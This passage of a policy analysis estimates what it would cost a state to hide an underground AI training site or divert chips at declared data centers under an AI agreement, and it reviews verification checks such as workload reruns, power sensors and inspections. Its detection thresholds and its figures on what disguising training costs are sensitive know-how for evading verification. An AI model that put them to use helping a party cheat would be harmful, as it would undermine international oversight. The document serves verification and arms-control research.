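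The table's times for building openly are the earlier figures from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, which are 13 months on average for sites with their own power, 18 months in their model, and 30 months with the extra year for bringing the whole site into use. The first two cover only the time until a site starts operating, so the table slightly overstates the delay in those columns.

Doing the work in parallel saves a lot of time. If the state ordered engines only after it finished digging, and installed equipment only after the engines arrived, the totals would be 31, 49 and 72 months.

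On these assumptions, using a disused mine would save the state between zero and nine months, because it would still have to wait for its engines even if it had no digging to do. The mine would save a year or more only if the state already had a power plant.

Building could take longer than in the slow case. Cheyenne Mountain took about six years, and a state that ordered a transformer in month 9 and waited five years for it, as some buyers have, would also take about six years to open its site.

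### If others keep racing

Suppose the largest training runs grow by a factor of g each year and a project takes d years. While the builders work, the frontier moves ahead by a factor of:

> growth of the frontier = g^d

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the annual growth factor g has been 5 since 2020, which compounds to a factor of 25 over a two-year wait. The estimate's 90 percent confidence interval is 4 to 6, which gives a two-year range of 16 to 36.

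Growth may be slower in future. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the estimated compute of OpenAI's runs grew only about threefold a year. Part of the past growth also came from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year. It expects them to reach nine months in about 2027, and runs longer than that make little economic sense. Without the increase in training time, the growth rate would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

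Chip supply may also slow growth. Leading companies have been expanding faster than the world's total stock of AI chips, partly because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI expects their expansion to depend more on global chip production as their share grows. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

| Yearly growth of the frontier | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
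|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (as fast as chip sales) | 2.5 | 6 | 16 | 39 |
| 3.6 (if runs stop getting longer) | 3.6 | 13 | 47 | 170 |
| 5 (the trend since 2020) | 5 | 25 | 125 | 625 |

Only part of this is due to concealment, because an open site started on the same day would also fall behind during construction. The 6 to 18 months that hiding adds would widen the gap with the frontier by a factor of 2 to 11 at the trend rate, or 1.6 to 4 if the frontier grew only as fast as chip sales.

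A government would still care about the whole gap between its hidden model and the leading ones. Over the 31 months of the middle schedule, the largest training run would grow between 11-fold and 64-fold. The site's 100-day run, which would use about a third as much computing as Astra, would then be between 1/35 and 1/210 the size of the largest run. GPT-4 used about 1/48 as much computing as Astra, so the hidden model would be roughly as far behind as GPT-4 is now, or much further. Better algorithms wouldn't close the gap, since the leaders would use them too.

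A race could continue even after the two leading countries had signed. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think that an American–Chinese agreement, if nobody enforced it in other countries, would hold until the next developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. A hidden site that takes two and a half years to build would open after that.

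Other agreements would let the frontier advance at a controlled pace. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, the United States and China would raise a ceiling on capabilities together. Astral Codex Ten describes them raising it at the same rate and at the same time. In that case, g is roughly the rate at which the ceiling rises. If that rate were equivalent to doubling training compute each year, a 13-month delay would leave a secret project behind by a factor of about 2 in training compute.

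### If the agreement stops the frontier

When nobody may train anything larger than Astra, g is 1 and a delay of any length doesn't put the hidden site further behind. The site would take 11 months to match Astra whether it opened next year or in four years.

Better algorithms could make that target easier to reach during construction. Scher and colleagues use a threefold improvement each year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, gives a similar central estimate of 2.8-fold a year, based on the finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly improvement of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

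| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Days to match Astra now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 331 | 331 | 331 | 331 |
| 1.8-fold | 331 | 184 | 102 | 57 |
| 3-fold | 331 | 110 | 37 | 12 |
| 5.3-fold | 331 | 62 | 12 | 2 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a site that opened after two years could match Astra in about 100 days. But the training time saved is shorter than the delay. At threefold a year, a site that opened one year later would save 221 days of training, so it would finish about five months later.

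These rates may not apply to the largest models. Ho and colleagues studied models released up to 2023 and measured how well the models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to what people can do with them.

A secret project also needs research. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban work on algorithms that leads toward superintelligence. If the ban worked, the state would have to rely on its own secret researchers for improvements, and they would have little computing for experiments until the site opened. If the ban failed, or the agreement did not restrict research, the state could use what others published. The outcome is hard to predict because Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their analysis leaves open how far a research ban could slow the fall in the computing needed.

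Published improvements would also help law-abiding developers, but under a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the hidden site's 100-day run would always use 300 times as much computing as the largest legal run.

How much this lead matters depends on what the state wants. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that a country hiding 1.5 percent of its computing would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI systems. An extra year of construction is a small part of that. But a state that only wanted a stronger model than its rivals could legally train might have one after its first training run.

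The freeze also has to last long enough for the state to finish building. Astral Codex Ten compares START and New START, the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which together held for a few decades, with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement collapsed after two years, a state on the middle schedule would still be seven months from finishing, with an expensive, half-built data center that it no longer needed to hide.

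A finished hidden site would also lose its lead quickly if the agreement ended. Epoch AI now estimates Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and a site that size could repeat the hidden site's 100-day run in about a week.

### Whether stored chips lose their value

The earlier estimate of about $620 million a year for storing the computers and network during construction assumes that better chips keep arriving.

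Computing performance per dollar has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a chip bought for $30,000 would be worth about $20,000 after one year and $13,500 after two, because buyers could get the same performance from new hardware at those prices. The gains come in steps, however. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market.

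If an agreement stopped the production of AI chips, the state's chips would not become outdated while they sat unused. The $2.6 billion the state spent on computers and their network would still be tied up, which at 6 percent interest would cost about $156 million a year. Chips that are switched off wear out slowly, so there would be little else to pay for.

| What happens to new AI chips | Cost of storing the hardware for 31 months |
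|---|---|
| Factories keep making better ones | About $1.6 billion |
| Production stops | About $400 million |

An agreement could also allow production and track every new chip. The state would then have to rely on its old chips while other countries' declared sites moved to newer ones. If work per watt improved at the yearly rate Scher and Thiergart cite, a declared site could do more than three times as much computing on 150 MW after 31 months as it could with the old chips. This gap would be a serious disadvantage for the state if the agreement collapsed, but as long as the agreement held, the hidden site would still be the only one training above the limit.

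### Each extra year is another chance of discovery

If other states have the same chance q of discovering the site each year, and each year's chance is independent of the last, then:

> chance that the site stays secret for n years = (1 − q)^n

If the site has a 30 percent chance of being discovered each year, it has a 49 percent chance of staying secret for two years and a 24 percent chance for four.

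Nobody seems to have published a yearly discovery rate for hidden data centers, but three Middle Eastern nuclear sites give a rough one. Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar were secret for about 10.5 years in total before others exposed them. That is one exposure every 3.5 years, or a yearly chance of discovery of 25 to 30 percent. Three cases would fit any rate from about 6 to 50 percent, and the sample leaves out secrets that lasted. Adding Iraq's enrichment program, which stayed mostly hidden for about nine years, lowers the estimate to around 20 percent.

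A government would care most about keeping the secret until its first training run ended. After that, it could copy the finished model elsewhere, and finding the site would no longer undo the violation. The table adds 100 days of training to each schedule.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Fast (22 months) | Middle (34 months) | Slow (51 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 74% | 64% |
| 30% | 52% | 36% | 22% |
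| 50% | 28% | 14% | 5% |

In the middle case, hiding adds 13 months. If the chance of detection is 30 percent a year, that delay lowers the chance of finishing in secret from 53 percent to 36 percent. If the frontier had stopped advancing, this would probably be the delay's largest drawback.

The chance of detection would change from year to year. Teague and colleagues argue that a seabed site is most exposed while ships are laying it. Construction on land also brings in people and companies that the finished site wouldn't need. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could learn about hidden sites from data center suppliers' public statements and private records, and from news reports and social media posts about construction.

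Several methods that are each unlikely to expose a secret site can have a much better chance together. In response to the objection that countries would cheat, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) list supplier audits, analysis of satellite images and power use, inspections and whistleblowers. If four independent methods each had an 8 percent chance of exposing the site in a year, together they would have a 28 percent chance. Real methods overlap, so the combined chance could be lower if one lapse in secrecy would trigger several of them, or higher if inspectors can use a clue from one method to decide where to look.

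A state could try to reduce its risk of discovery by building faster, but more workers and trucks would attract more attention. If the chance of discovery were 30 percent a year at the slower pace, finishing in half the time would reduce the total risk only if the yearly chance stayed below 51 percent, which is the combined risk of two years at 30 percent.

### Starting before the agreement

A state that digs a cavern and fills it with chips before it signs has broken no agreement. It starts cheating when it signs and leaves the site off its declaration. Any work it finishes beforehand shortens the period in which discovery would prove a violation.

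Talks usually give plenty of warning of an agreement. Negotiators took about a year over New START, and 20 months passed between the interim nuclear deal with Iran and the final one. A state that started its project 20 months before signing would have about 14 months left on the middle schedule, including the first training run. At a 30 percent yearly chance of discovery, it would have a 65 percent chance of finishing in secret, compared with 36 percent if it had started at signing. The 65 percent figure is too high because it assumes nobody was looking before the agreement, and intelligence agencies already watch their rivals' AI programs.

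Chips are also easier to get before tracking begins. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is more than six times what the example site needs, even though export controls were already in place. Companies also stock up when they know a rule is coming. IFP, an American think tank, reports that news of planned American controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, leaked almost six months early and that Huawei stockpiled a year's supply. Storing memory is easier than building a data center, so this example is better evidence about stockpiling chips than about building caverns.

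An early start also has drawbacks. The frontier keeps advancing during the talks, so a chip bought a year before signing would be worth about a third less by then, even if the agreement later stopped production. The state also has to guess what limits the agreement will set. If the talks failed, it could run the site openly, but it would have paid for digging it didn't need.

A state that builds early may also leave better evidence, because its suppliers have no reason yet to keep quiet. Satellite companies keep old images and sellers keep invoices, so inspectors could check both once the agreement took effect. An agreement that counted only the chips each party held when it signed would miss much of what a state had done to prepare. Negotiators could ask each party to account for its chips from a date well before the talks began, but they would have to rely on existing sales records, which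 don't show where most chips are.

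## What does the whole bill for a hidden site come to?

Hiding the example site would add about $1.6 billion, or 43 percent, to the $3.8 billion it would cost in the open. The added cost would be closer to $600 million if nearly everything went well, and about $4.5 billion if nearly everything went badly. How the state gets and stores its chips accounts for more of that range than the rock, the engines or the river.

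### The bill, item by item

In the low case, the state converts an old mine near a cold river and has its own chip factories, so it can install new chips at the end and replace faulty ones. In the middle case, the state digs a new cavern by a river, runs gas engines, and stores its chips for 31 months under an agreement that has stopped chip production. In the high case, the site has no river, and the state burns diesel in expensive turbines in an underground hall and leaves its chips in storage while other countries buy better ones.

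All costs are in millions of dollars and include one year of operation.

| Item | Open site | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and network | 2,600 | 2,600 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Building, land, ordinary electrical and cooling plant | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Digging and lining | 0 | 75 | 230 | 540 |
| Installing that plant underground | 0 | 90 | 180 | 360 |
| Carrying the heat away | 0 | 60 | 80 | 400 |
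| Power plant | 0 | 360 | 500 | 830 |
| Fuel and upkeep, minus the open site's electricity bill | 0 | −35 | −35 | 160 |
| Security | 0 | 35 | 120 | 300 |
| Spare chips | 0 | 0 | 165 | 330 |
| Storing the computers | 0 | 0 | 400 | 1,600 |
| **Total** | **3,800** | **4,385** | **5,440** | **8,320** |
| Extra cost | | 15% | 43% | 119% |
| Useful FLOP in the first year | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 9.8 × 10²⁶ | 8.6 × 10²⁶ |
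| Useful FLOP per dollar | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ |

Most of these figures come from the earlier estimates for each part. The installation row is based on the assumption that working underground adds an eighth, a quarter or a half to the $720 million cost of electrical and cooling plant. In the high case, removing the heat requires $230 million of air shafts, each 200 m deep, and $170 million of extra engines to run the chillers. Slow restarts by a poorly staffed crew also waste 22 percent of the training in the high case and half as much in the middle case.

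The table slightly overstates the cost, because a cavern would replace part of the building and the engines would replace some backup generators. It also leaves out the cost of opening 13 months late, except for storing the computers. The high case uses pessimistic assumptions throughout, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

Each unit of useful computing costs 1.6 times as much as at the open site in the middle case and 2.8 times as much in the high case.

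### Do the chips swamp everything else?

In the middle case, digging adds only 6 percent to the cost of the open site, but digging, installation, heat removal and the power plant together add 26 percent. The computers' share of the total falls from 68 percent at the open site to 48 percent at the hidden one. The common argument that chips cost so much that a state would hardly notice an expensive building around them is therefore true only of each construction item alone.

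Construction still could not easily double the bill. With the same computers and no lost training, everything else would have to cost $5 billion instead of $1.2 billion. Building at Cheyenne Mountain's price per cubic meter, which included protection against nuclear attack, would account for much of that increase.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared open sites in different countries. Differences in labor and land prices had little effect on the total.

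The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their middle values. If useful computing at the open site costs 1.00, it costs 1.61 in the middle case.

| Assumption | Range tested | Cost of useful computing |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the computers | Nothing to $1.6 billion | 1.49 to 1.96 |
| Extra training lost to downtime | None to 22% | 1.43 to 1.84 |
| Extra price for smuggled servers | None to 40% | 1.61 to 1.83 |
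| Power plant | $360 million to $830 million | 1.57 to 1.71 |
| Digging and lining | $75 million to $540 million | 1.56 to 1.70 |
| Carrying the heat away | $60 million to $400 million | 1.60 to 1.70 |
| Spare chips | Nothing to $330 million | 1.56 to 1.66 |
| Security | $35 million to $300 million | 1.58 to 1.66 |
| Installing plant underground | $90 million to $360 million | 1.58 to 1.66 |
| Fuel and upkeep | $35 million saved to $160 million extra | 1.61 to 1.67 |

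Storing the computers makes the most difference, and that cost depends less on the builders than on whether the agreement stops chip production.

The quality of the crew comes next. A crew that loses 22 percent of the training instead of 11 percent hurts the state as much as spending another $770 million on the building. A state that saved money by leaving its best engineers out of the secret project would probably lose more than it saved.

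The price of smuggled servers is the hardest of these to estimate. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes a reported order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, for a customer in China. That is $50,000 per chip, compared with $19,000 per H100-equivalent in the table. Part of the gap arises because newer chips deliver more computing per dollar. Similar servers probably sold openly for around $35,000 per chip at the time, which would make the markup about 40 percent. A 40 percent markup on the $1.9 billion for servers would add $760 million, more than three times the middle estimate for digging. A state that takes the chips from its own companies avoids the markup.

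### What secrecy has cost other builders

No public study seems to separate the cost of secrecy from the cost of the unusual things governments build in secret. The figures that press accounts and histories usually give for a few projects provide a rough idea.

The closest comparison is the Utah Data Center, which the US National Security Agency finished in about 2014. It cost about $1.5 billion to build, without the computers, and can draw 65 MW. That is $23 million per megawatt, about three times the $8 million per megawatt that the example site's buildings and plant would cost if built openly. Tripling the example site's non-computer cost would add about $2.4 billion, which is close to the high case without storage and spares. But only about a tenth of the Utah floor space holds servers, so much of the difference probably paid for offices and support buildings. The agency also built the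 center in full view, under a public budget, so its price reflects the cost of guarding a building's contents rather than hiding the building.

The US government secretly built the Greenbrier bunker in West Virginia between 1958 and 1962 as a refuge for Congress, beneath a new wing of a luxury hotel that gave the builders a reason to dig. It has about 10,500 m² of floor and cost $14 million, or about $150 million today. At that price, the example site's 30,000 m² would cost $430 million, which is within the range for digging and lining even though the bunker also had blast doors, dormitories and its own power plant. The bunker stayed secret until the *Washington Post* revealed it in 1992. So a good cover story doesn't have to be expensive, although the bunker's builders didn't have to get rid of 150 MW of heat.

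Secrecy can make a project harder to manage. In January 1991, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cancelled the A-12, a secret Navy stealth bomber that was more than $1 billion over a price ceiling of about $4.8 billion. Critics partly blamed access rules that had kept some reviewers from seeing the problems. The F-117 stealth fighter was just as secret but flew 31 months after approval, so secrecy doesn't always cause such problems. If the hidden site overran by 25 percent on everything except the computers, their spares and their storage, the middle case would rise by about $580 million, or 15 percent of the price of the open site.

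The US government estimated that it spent about $18 billion protecting classified information in 2017, roughly 3 percent of its defense spending. The low case puts the cost of secrecy at the same 3 percent of the $1.2 billion in non-computer costs. The middle and high cases use 10 and 25 percent, which are guesses.

A hidden site would also need protection against spies and saboteurs, and copying the design of an open site would not be enough. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, researchers found that even the most advanced American sites under construction are probably vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, and warned that owners may be unable to upgrade them later.

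### Models of covert computing

Published models of covert AI programs mostly estimate numbers of chips and omit the cost in dollars. The AI Futures Project made the most detailed one for its Plan A. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the project, quotes the model's main result. If China began diverting chips a year before a deal, and the United States enforced the deal competently, China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without leaving unambiguous evidence. The project gives an 80 percent chance that the true share falls in that range.

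In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, another member puts the median at about 0.5 percent. That would be 75,000 H100-equivalents of the world's stock in January 2026, or three-quarters of the example site, and the range would be 15,000 to 210,000. The 1.5 percent in Astral Codex Ten's account of the plan is therefore near the pessimistic end.

Plan A assumes that the world's stock will be far larger by the time of a deal. According to the same commenter, the median estimate for a covert program is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for any chance of discovery. That equals 15 example sites and would draw about 2,250 MW with H100-class chips, or about 550 MW if work per watt improved 1.6-fold a year for three years. Even with all the chips, a program on that scale would run into the limits on heat, engines and digging. The project says its estimates are substantially uncertain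 and that its members had different intuitions about them.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also puts the chance of a covert project overtaking the deal at around 20 percent, and cites a co-author's estimate that the deal has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years. Both are personal judgments, but they imply that the deal is more likely to break down or degrade than to be overtaken by a covert project.

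Teague and colleagues expected "large cost and schedule penalties" for their seabed site but did not estimate them in dollars. The site would need 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. They think laying cables, preparing the seabed and lowering the pods could be the largest extra cost compared with building on land.

Hiding training at a known site can also require extra computing. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the best method of disguising training from power monitors needed 93 percent more computing for the same result, a larger penalty than a hidden site faces in the middle case.

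### Smaller and larger sites

The extra cost changes with size, but not in a simple way. The figures below use the middle assumptions and H100-class chips.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Price in the open | Extra cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 MW in an ordinary building | 10,000 | $380 million | $45 million (12%) |
| 15 MW underground | 10,000 | $380 million | $200 million (53%) |
| 150 MW underground | 100,000 | $3.8 billion | $1.6 billion (43%) |
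| 1,000 MW underground | 670,000 | $25 billion | $11 billion (43%) |

A small underground site is relatively expensive because its access tunnel has to be nearly as long as a large site's. But a state might not need to put 15 MW underground. In an ordinary industrial building with a grid connection, it would pay extra only for security, spares and perhaps a year of storage. Money is hardly an obstacle at that size, but the state would be relying on nobody looking closely at the building. If it linked many such sites to train one model, it would also have to hide the link. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that several detection methods together make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret.

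At 1,000 MW, the $11 billion extra is probably too low, because it is scaled up from the middle case. An open site could also cost more than the table assumes. SNS's *Conflating an AI Race with a Massive Economic Attack* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that a planned 10 GW project in Ohio could cost more than $500 billion including chips, or $50 million per megawatt. That is twice the table's price, mainly because newer chips provide more computing per megawatt and cost more per megawatt.

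A rich government might still find $36 billion for the whole 1,000 MW site. Other things would stop it sooner:

- **Chips.** The site would need 670,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the site would take between a seventh and more than a third of the country's supply. Companies would notice that much computing disappearing.
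- **Engines.** With spare machines, the plant would need about 1,670 MW of them, nearly half of what INNIO made in 2025, and 4,300 tonnes of gas a day.
- **Heat.** If the engines were also underground, the cooling water would have to carry away about 1,600 MW. To keep the warming below what satellites can detect, even with perfect mixing, the river would need to carry 1,900 m³ a second, almost two-thirds of the Yenisei's flow at Krasnoyarsk-26.
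- **Digging.** One access tunnel allows enough excavation for 270 to 540 MW in two years, so the state would need two to four tunnels or several more years.

Up to about 150 MW, a state with enough chips can solve most of these problems by paying more. Beyond about 300 MW, it needs a very large river, a gas pipeline and several tunnels into good rock, a rare combination that spending more does little to create. A state that can hide only a few tens of thousands of chips is limited to a much smaller site, however much it spends on the cavern.

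## Would it be cheaper to divert declared commercial data centers?

A state that already has large declared data centers could avoid almost all of the $1.6 billion penalty by using some of their chips for forbidden work. Companies have already built the facilities and supplied them with power and cooling, for a purpose that nobody questions. Satellite photographs wouldn't reveal the diversion, because the cooling towers look the same whatever the chips are running.

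A state that diverted declared data centers would pay nothing for digging, engines or years of storage, and it could start training at once. Inspectors or staff might still notice the diversion, and any attempt to disguise the work could waste computing.

### Two percent of a large site

Suppose a company declares a site that draws 1,000 MW, which at 1.5 kilowatts per chip runs about 667,000 H100-equivalents. If the state secretly takes 2 percent of it, the sums are:

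> 2% of 1,000 MW = 20 MW, or about 13,000 H100-equivalents
>
> 13,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds = about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days

That is nearly twice the computing OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. At Epoch AI's rates, owning and running that much equipment for 100 days costs about $31 million, and the state could take the equipment from the company. Hiding 10,000 chips underground would add about $200 million to their cost.

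A 2 percent gap would also be hard to notice. Data centers typically use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, so a site's total electricity use could vary by much more than that gap for innocent reasons.

A diversion this small falls well short of frontier scale. The state would have to divert 15 percent of the declared site to match the example site's 100,000 chips, and half of it to match GPT-6 Astra's run in 100 days. Customers and staff would be much more likely to notice diversions that large. But a state that diverted 2 percent could start 31 months before the underground site opened on the middle schedule. In that time the diverted chips could perform about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the underground site would perform in its first 100 days, though over a series of runs rather than in one large run.

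### Secret diversion and open breakout

Diversion works only until someone detects it. In an open breakout, by contrast, a state expels the inspectors and uses all its computing power. The term comes from nuclear policy, where "breakout time" means how long a state would need to make enough material for a bomb once it stopped claiming to comply. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep that time at a year or more.

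The same idea gives much shorter times for AI computing. The table assumes chips achieve 35 percent of their rated speed and uses ChinaTalk's central estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China's whole stock.

| Route | H100-equivalents | Total in 100 days | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret diversion of 2% of a 1,000 MW site | 13,000 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 days | 25 days | 7 years |
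| Breakout with the whole site | 667,000 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 71 minutes | 12 hours | 50 days |
| Breakout with China's whole stock | 2.8 million | 8 × 10²⁷ | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |

The last row is a theoretical limit, because no state could quickly use all its chips on one model. But a breakout at a single large site would exceed the strictest ban's threshold before other governments could finish a first emergency meeting. With a ban at 10²⁷, those governments would have about seven weeks to respond.

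Secret diversion produces far less computing than a breakout, but the other parties may get no warning. In a breakout they know at once, and a rival with similar data centers could start its own run the same week. A breakout therefore makes most sense for a state that is well ahead in chips, or one that thinks the agreement is about to fail anyway.

Treaties usually require notice before a member leaves. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months for an AI agreement. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and is starting to build a site for them. Members would need to be able to leave soon enough to stay ahead, and the fastest anyone has built a frontier data center is about four months. That notice period would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile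 of 86 agreements compared in earlier research.

Scher and colleagues want a state to give a year's notice before it withdraws, as in the Outer Space Treaty. During that year the state would have to remove its large chip clusters under international supervision, so that it left without the means to train a dangerous model. If it honored these terms, no breakout would be possible.

A state that had decided to break out would probably ignore both rules. Finke assumes that the parties can't switch off one another's chips, and concludes that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The legal position might also stay unclear for years. The United Nations, for example, still doesn't recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

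Physical arrangements could do more than notice periods. Scher and colleagues suggest building new chips with locks that need regular approval from several parties, so the other parties could disable the chips of a state that left the agreement. They also suggest putting important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it. Neither arrangement exists, and the locks would not affect the millions of chips companies have already installed.

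### Checks on declared sites

An agreement could make secret diversion much harder by requiring each site to account for its chips' time. Inspectors would know how many chips a site has and how long they have been there, so they could look for time that nobody has explained:

> unexplained chip time = total chip time − time spent on checked work − confirmed idle time

The 1,000 MW site has about 1.6 billion chip-hours in 100 days, and the 2 percent diversion would use 32 million of them. The operator would have to report those hours as other work, and several kinds of checks could test the report.

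**Rerunning declared work** tests whether the chips did what the operator claims. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes putting devices on the network cables to record hashes of the traffic, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The operator would keep the data, so its business secrets would stay on site. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to give the matching data to a secure on-site computer, which would repeat the work.

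Random sampling works because inspectors need to catch only one false record. If 2 percent of the records were false and inspectors reran 150 of them, the chance that they would miss every false one is:

> 0.98¹⁵⁰ = about 5%

With 230 samples it falls to 1 percent. This assumes that the records cover everything the chips did and that a rerun would expose any false record, both of which are hard to guarantee.

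**Network sensors** help with the first of those. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes hashing and timestamping all traffic entering or leaving a data center. If the operator can later show that its declared work accounts for all of that traffic, inspectors have good reason to think the site did nothing else.

**Power sensors** can detect large training runs because the chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, which makes their power use rise and fall in step. In the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, a meter outside the operator's control detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs. The false alarm rate was 1 percent for each five-minute observation, which would mean about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Judging a whole day's readings together worked better.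 It caught at least 87 percent of runs even with the most effective disguise the researchers found, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

Disguising a run also takes extra computing, from the 93 percent mentioned earlier up to 267 percent. With that overhead, the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the example would do the work of only 1.1 to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or the state would have to divert 4 to 7 percent of the site to make up the difference. Diversion would still be cheap, since even 267 percent more computing would raise its cost only from $31 million to about $114 million.

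The researchers measured the penalty in small training runs and had no power data from a real data center. Their simulated runs used most of the site's power, so the results don't show that one meter at the gate could detect a run on 2 percent of a site. Inspectors would probably need meters on individual halls or racks.

Measuring total power is less useful. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone limit hidden computing only weakly. Even with reruns and other restrictions, the readings could rule out only hidden work above about 5.9 percent of capacity, almost three times the share diverted in the example.

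**Inspection** backs up all of these, because someone has to check that the meters are still connected and the chips are still in their racks. Inspectors can also confirm that chips are switched off, which is much easier than working out what running chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten follow Scher and colleagues in using shutdown as the fallback. If inspectors can't tell whether a group of chips complies, the operator turns it off, and as a last resort the whole site shuts down.

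### What exists in 2026

Nobody yet uses any of these checks under an international AI agreement. For each check, the table shows how many of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include it, and how developed it is.

| Check | Proposals that include it | Already available | Still to be developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 of 8 | Long experience from nuclear inspections | An inspectorate with rights to enter data centers |
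| Reports of computing use | 5 of 8 | Operators' own records | A way to check them that protects secrets |
| Sensors outside the chips | 4 of 8 | Power meters and fiber-optic splitters | Tamper-proof versions, and tests at real sites |
| Functions built into chips | 4 of 8 | Security features in many current chips | Versions that rival states would trust |
| Rerunning declared work | 3 of 8 | Methods for repeating some AI work exactly on different chips | A secure place to do it, and tests against a determined cheat |

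Laboratory results are better than any from the field. In a 2026 experiment cited in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around a chip's power cables and distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. Their sensor took readings about a million times as often as a whole-building meter would, and an agreement is unlikely to allow inspectors that close to every chip.

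Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start with relatively little preparation, but that the technical checks could probably be evaded until researchers had made substantial progress on them. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judged that states could not yet verify rules on data center computing, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special hardware in data centers and a separate data center that both sides have checked and trust. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss.

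Cankaya is aiming for equipment that technicians could add to existing data centers faster, within weeks or months. He wants it to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. For the 1,000 MW site, with about $17 billion of computers and networking, that means less than $1.7 billion, and ideally less than $170 million. His design is a working draft, and he asks readers to find its mistakes.

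It doesn't need to be perfect. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography for adversaries who can't afford to get caught:

> cheating doesn't pay if: chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

To deter a diversion that the checks have a 30 percent chance of catching, the state's loss from getting caught has to be more than 3.3 times what it hopes to gain. At 95 percent, the loss only has to be slightly larger than the gain.

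False alarms make the rule harder to apply. A hash that doesn't match could result from cheating, faulty software or a random memory error. If inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, Cankaya warns, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they accepted every excuse, a cheat could blame its violations on malfunctions. He wants the parties to test the equipment for common faults beforehand and agree on how an investigation would proceed. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, daily power checks at 100 honest sites would produce one false alarm every ten days on average.

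### Chips that were never declared

A state could also leave some chips out of its declaration and put them in ordinary industrial buildings, without needing a cavern or interfering with a monitored site. Teague and colleagues think such buildings present "an even lower barrier" than underground sites, but they say so in a closing remark of their paper about the seabed and don't compare the buildings with diversion.

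The table compares this option with the others, using the middle estimates for the hidden sites. The wait given for the ordinary building applies if it already has a suitable power supply.

| Route | H100-equivalents | Extra cost per H100-equivalent | Wait before training starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting 2% of a declared site, with no checks | 13,000 | Almost nothing | None |
| Undeclared chips in an ordinary 15 MW building | 10,000 | $4,500 | 4 to 12 months |
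| Underground site, 150 MW | 100,000 | $16,000 | 31 months |

Diverting declared data centers is the cheapest option if nobody checks them. Good checks would probably make the ordinary building the better choice, because it would have none of the equipment described above. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* excludes undeclared chips from its scope, and Cankaya's system covers only the hardware connected to it.

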